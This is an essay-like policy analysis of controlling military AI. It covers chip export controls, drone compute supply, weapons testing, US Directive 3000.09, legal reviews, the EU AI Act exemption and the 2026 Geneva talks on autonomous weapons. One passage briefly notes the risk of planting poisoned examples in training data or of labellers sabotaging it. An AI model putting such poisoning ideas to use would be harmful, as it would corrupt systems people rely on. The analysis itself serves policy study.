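Data is in one respect a better point of control than weights, because much of it goes out of date. A published model will work as well next year as it does today, but records of where people's phones were last spring are little help to an army trying to locate those people now. The Ukrainian team Avengers found that models trained on roadside cameras became much less useful when the front moved. A government can therefore reduce the value of a system an enemy already has by cutting off fresh data.

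Ukraine's defence ministry already restricts access to its own footage, but it can't stop Russia from filming the same battlefield from the other side.

### Chips and small computers

The number of chips an army needs depends heavily on the step. On the assumptions used earlier, one Nvidia A100 could have fine-tuned ChatBIT in just under seven hours. To stretch that to a month, an export control would have to limit the laboratory to about a hundredth of one A100's computing power.

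Pretraining a large model takes far more computing than fine-tuning one. At the efficiency Meta achieved with LLaMA-13B, the estimated computing for GPT-5 would take about 114 million A100-hours. If the smugglers caught with $160 million worth of chips had sent all 6,400 or so to one laboratory, and each chip did three times the work of an A100, the laboratory would have needed to run them together for about eight months. With a hundred of the chips, the job would take more than 40 years. Chip controls can therefore considerably delay a country's next large model without preventing the fine-tuning of current ones.

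Chip export controls can limit how widely an army uses a large model. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B needs eight H100s, even at reduced precision, and can serve only so many officers at once. An army with 16 H100s could run two copies, perhaps enough for one headquarters. But this constraint weakens every year as smaller models improve, and China makes its own chips.

Drones need much smaller computers, such as the Jetson Orin modules that resellers supply for Russia's V2U. The V2U reportedly makes 30 to 50 flights a day. If Russia lost a module on every flight, it would need 11,000 to 18,000 a year, which would cost $3 million to $5 million at $300 each. If better enforcement tripled the price, Russia would pay roughly $7 million to $11 million more a year, a trivial amount for a war on this scale.

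Investigators may be able to trace the supply from wreckage by reading a serial number and asking the manufacturer who bought the module. The government can then sanction that reseller, but this takes months, and another reseller can take over in the meantime. A government could do better by requiring distributors to report unusually large orders, since a robotics class might buy 30 modules but seldom 3,000. But buyers could split their orders or switch to Chinese chips, and a drone that only has to follow a target chosen by its pilot needs less computing power.

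### Buying and testing weapons

A government buying a weapon can refuse to pay until the supplier has shown how the weapon works, and it can withdraw a weapon that fails.

Khlaaf and her co-authors want armed forces to insist on traceability, meaning that a supplier must document every component and dataset in a system. They worry that someone could plant harmful examples on web pages that AI companies later use for training, or that the people who label the data could sabotage it. A strict version of this rule would exclude every open release that Mozilla examined. An army that adopted it would have to train its own model or accept a weaker one, and few defence ministries would do either while a rival used the best models available. *Mind the Gap* also concedes that models built only for the military would still make mistakes and leak data.

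Ordinary weapons tests don't fit AI well. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* notes that certification procedures were designed for more predictable machines and that no binding standards exist for designing, testing or deploying military AI. A model that learned to find vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. Even a model trained on many landscapes can get worse at some of them if engineers keep adjusting it to pass tests in Europe, and its operators may not notice until they use it somewhere else.

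One proposal calls for closer oversight of any system that meets two conditions. The system must depend on machine learning in a way that creates risks such as misidentification or declining accuracy, and it must help to choose targets or apply force with some degree of autonomy. This includes software that only advises a commander, if it influences a decision to kill. Such a rule would cover Lavender and an intelligence chatbot that suggested targets, but not a chatbot that wrote supply reports. It also avoids the need to decide whether a weapon is "fully autonomous", which is hard for a drone that can switch modes during flight.

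Suppose an army wants to be 95 per cent confident that a drone mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle less than once in 1,000 times. If the drone makes no mistakes, the army needs about 3,000 independent tests, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is roughly 0.05. If the drone makes one mistake, the army needs about 4,700. To show the same for each of ten combinations of terrain and weather, it needs at least 30,000 tests.

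The main obstacle to these tests is time, because developers in Ukraine keep retraining their models and each new version needs testing again. Money matters less, since most of the tests can use stored pictures, and even 3,000 real flights with $600 drones would cost $1.8 million if every drone were lost. An army could automate the retesting if it kept a large set of labelled pictures that the developers had never seen, as Avengers does on a smaller scale. It would still have to keep adding pictures of new decoys, vehicles and seasons.

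The best-known national rule is US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every attack, although many people believe it does. A weapon that selects its own targets generally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before use, and it has to pass realistic tests. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if the need is urgent, and some defensive weapons are exempt from it.

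The directive applies wherever the software came from, so a contractor can't avoid it by starting with an open-weight model. But it covers weapons, not intelligence software, and it excludes cyber operations, where language models are most useful to attackers. It is also only a department policy, which the department's head can change without asking Congress. Its limits matter more since the dispute with Anthropic, because if suppliers have to accept "any lawful use", only the law and the Pentagon's own rules limit what it does with a model.

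### Legal reviews and the EU exemption

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to check whether a new weapon or way of fighting would break international law. Most countries have joined the protocol. The United States has not, though it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Each state carries out its own reviews and doesn't have to publish them, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a review was thorough or took place at all.

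AI makes it harder to say what the reviewers should examine. In September 2026 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. It covers any combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, notes that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The final wording requires only that they operate together.

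Sari gives the example of a network in which one sensor spots a possible target, another confirms it, and a program passes the result to the closest weapon. The combination of parts may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the description could include parts that are merely capable of contributing, and states might then have to review them under Article 36 even though they aren't weapons themselves.

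An open-weight model that sorts drone footage at a headquarters could be such a part. That would bring some intelligence software under legal review for the first time, which might be a gain, but it could also overwhelm the reviewers. An army's lawyers can examine a new missile every few years, but they can't examine every new version of every model that might one day supply data to a targeting network.

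The EU's AI Act, the most extensive AI law in force in Europe, doesn't fill the gap because it excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. The developer of a general-purpose open-weight model still has duties under the Act, because most of the model's users are civilians. But if a contractor turns the model into a targeting system for an army, that system is exempt. EU governments left national security out because they treat it as their own responsibility. Each government can therefore write rules for its own forces, but not for those of other countries.

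### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to develop international rules on autonomous weapons by 2028. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Government experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

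Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules immediately. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Geo News, 2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and raised procedural objections.

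The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross committee that promotes the laws of war, regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the physicist Max Tegmark complains that states are content to keep talking for a 14th year. The critics seem closer to the truth about the decision itself, which commits states only to more meetings. But the experts now have an agreed description and a list of possible elements, which they lacked a few years ago.

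Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told ABC News that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held for the two years of drafting, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete would grow about a hundredfold. Drone vision went from a "raw" technology to widespread use in roughly a year, though it doesn't follow that curve. Rules that named particular models or amounts of computing would probably be out of date before the experts had finished. The agreed description avoids this problem because it refers only to what a weapon can do.

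Relying on capability creates another problem. A drone that follows a target chosen by its pilot may need only new software to choose targets itself, and its owner can install that in minutes. This is the fastest kind of conversion that Vaynman and Volpe had in mind. If "capable" includes anything an update could add, the rules would cover a large share of the drones now flying in Ukraine. If it means only what the drone can do today, an army can avoid the rules by waiting to install the update until it needs it.

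Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also write one without the countries that object. Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and neither the United States nor Russia joined. Those treaties made the weapons less acceptable and led many armies to use them less. However, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, and the countries most likely to stay out include those with the most advanced weapons.

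### The same drone with four different owners

A cheap attack drone might carry a small Nvidia computer running an open-source object detector fine-tuned on pictures of military vehicles. How far a government can control such a drone depends mostly on who owns it.

If the drone belongs to the government's own army, the government can easily use every control except chip controls. It can require tests on pictures of civilian cars, demand a legal review, refuse to buy the drone, or order soldiers to approve each target. Parliament can cut the budget. Inspectors can examine the fine-tuning, since the government can order the contractor to keep records. But the government may lack the will to use these controls. In its dispute with Anthropic, the US government fought to remove the supplier's limits rather than add its own. Control also weakens in a desperate war, when volunteers build drones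 in workshops and units want them the same week.

An ally has its own government, but a supplier may influence it by providing something it needs. Until November 2024, the United States barred Ukraine from firing American long-range missiles deep into Russia, and Ukraine largely complied because it couldn't make the missiles itself. Seven months later, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones it had assembled from commercial parts and free software, without needing anyone's permission. Open models and code therefore reduce an ally's dependence on a supplier and the supplier's influence over it. The supplier can still bargain with things that are hard to replace, such as battlefield data, satellite images, money and air defence missiles. For drones like these, it could offer a good set of test images on condition that the ally uses it.

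A rival state would reject any such condition. Its opponents can restrict chips, sanction resellers and publish what they find in wreckage, but these measures would hinder it only a little. Anything more requires an agreement. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither can check that the other complies. That promise is easier to believe than most, since neither country wants software to start a nuclear war. Under an agreement on cheap drones, each side would gain by cheating and could deny it afterwards. The V2U, for example, could attack with or without a pilot, so a state that used it autonomously could claim that a pilot had been in control.

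An armed group's drone never passes through a procurement office or a legal review. The laws of war apply to organised groups in civil wars, but a group that deliberately attacks markets is unlikely to test its detector for mistakes. It also needs fewer drones than an army, so its order for 20 small computers could pass as one for a school project. Police and intelligence agencies would do better to look for explosives, detonators and money than for the model. Withholding or filtering models mostly affects groups like this, which have the fewest alternatives, while rules on weapons mostly affect armies that are already accountable to someone.

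### The case for controlling the later steps

Armies need large numbers of drones, and mass production is much harder to hide than fine-tuning. A rule that kept autonomous target selection out of mass-produced drones would prevent most of the possible harm, even if every army kept a few experimental models.

Rules on weapons also last longer than rules on models, and they do not restrict civilian researchers. For example, a ban on attacking people without human approval would not need revision if someone published a better detector.

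Commanders have their own reasons to want some of these rules. A drone that can't tell a farmer's car from an army truck may also attack a friendly truck. Testing standards that reduce such mistakes make a weapon more useful, so a government can introduce them without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This seems the strongest argument for the standards because it doesn't rely on trust. However, it applies only where the army's own interests are at stake, so an army that doesn't care about civilians will test only for friendly fire.

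### The case against

Opponents can reply that controls on the later steps are not necessarily adequate just because they are the only ones left. Rules on use mostly take effect after somebody has died. Investigators could read the target list from Zaporizhzhia only because the Russians had left the computer unencrypted, and the next army can quickly fix that by encrypting its own. Without such evidence, an army accused of using an autonomous weapon can claim that a human pilot was responsible.

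The rules also leave out much of what armies do with open-weight models. Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva talks concentrate on weapons that select and attack targets. An army can also use a language model to write its intelligence reports, find flaws in an enemy's software or draw up a list of people to kill. It can stay outside most of these rules by keeping a human at the end of the process, even though that person may approve each name in seconds.

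War also tends to weaken the rules. A drone that must wait for its pilot's approval may miss its target if its signal is jammed, while the enemy's drone does not wait. Each side then has a reason to drop the approval requirement, and neither can tell whether the other already has. Under these conditions, Vaynman and Volpe would expect an agreement on the technology to fail, and an agreement on behaviour to last only while both sides found it useful.

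Only the later steps remain for models that are already public. If a developer hasn't published a model, every earlier step is still available, including the decision not to release it. A government that relied entirely on weapons rules would give up those earlier chances with each new model, and would have less control over everyone else than over its own army.
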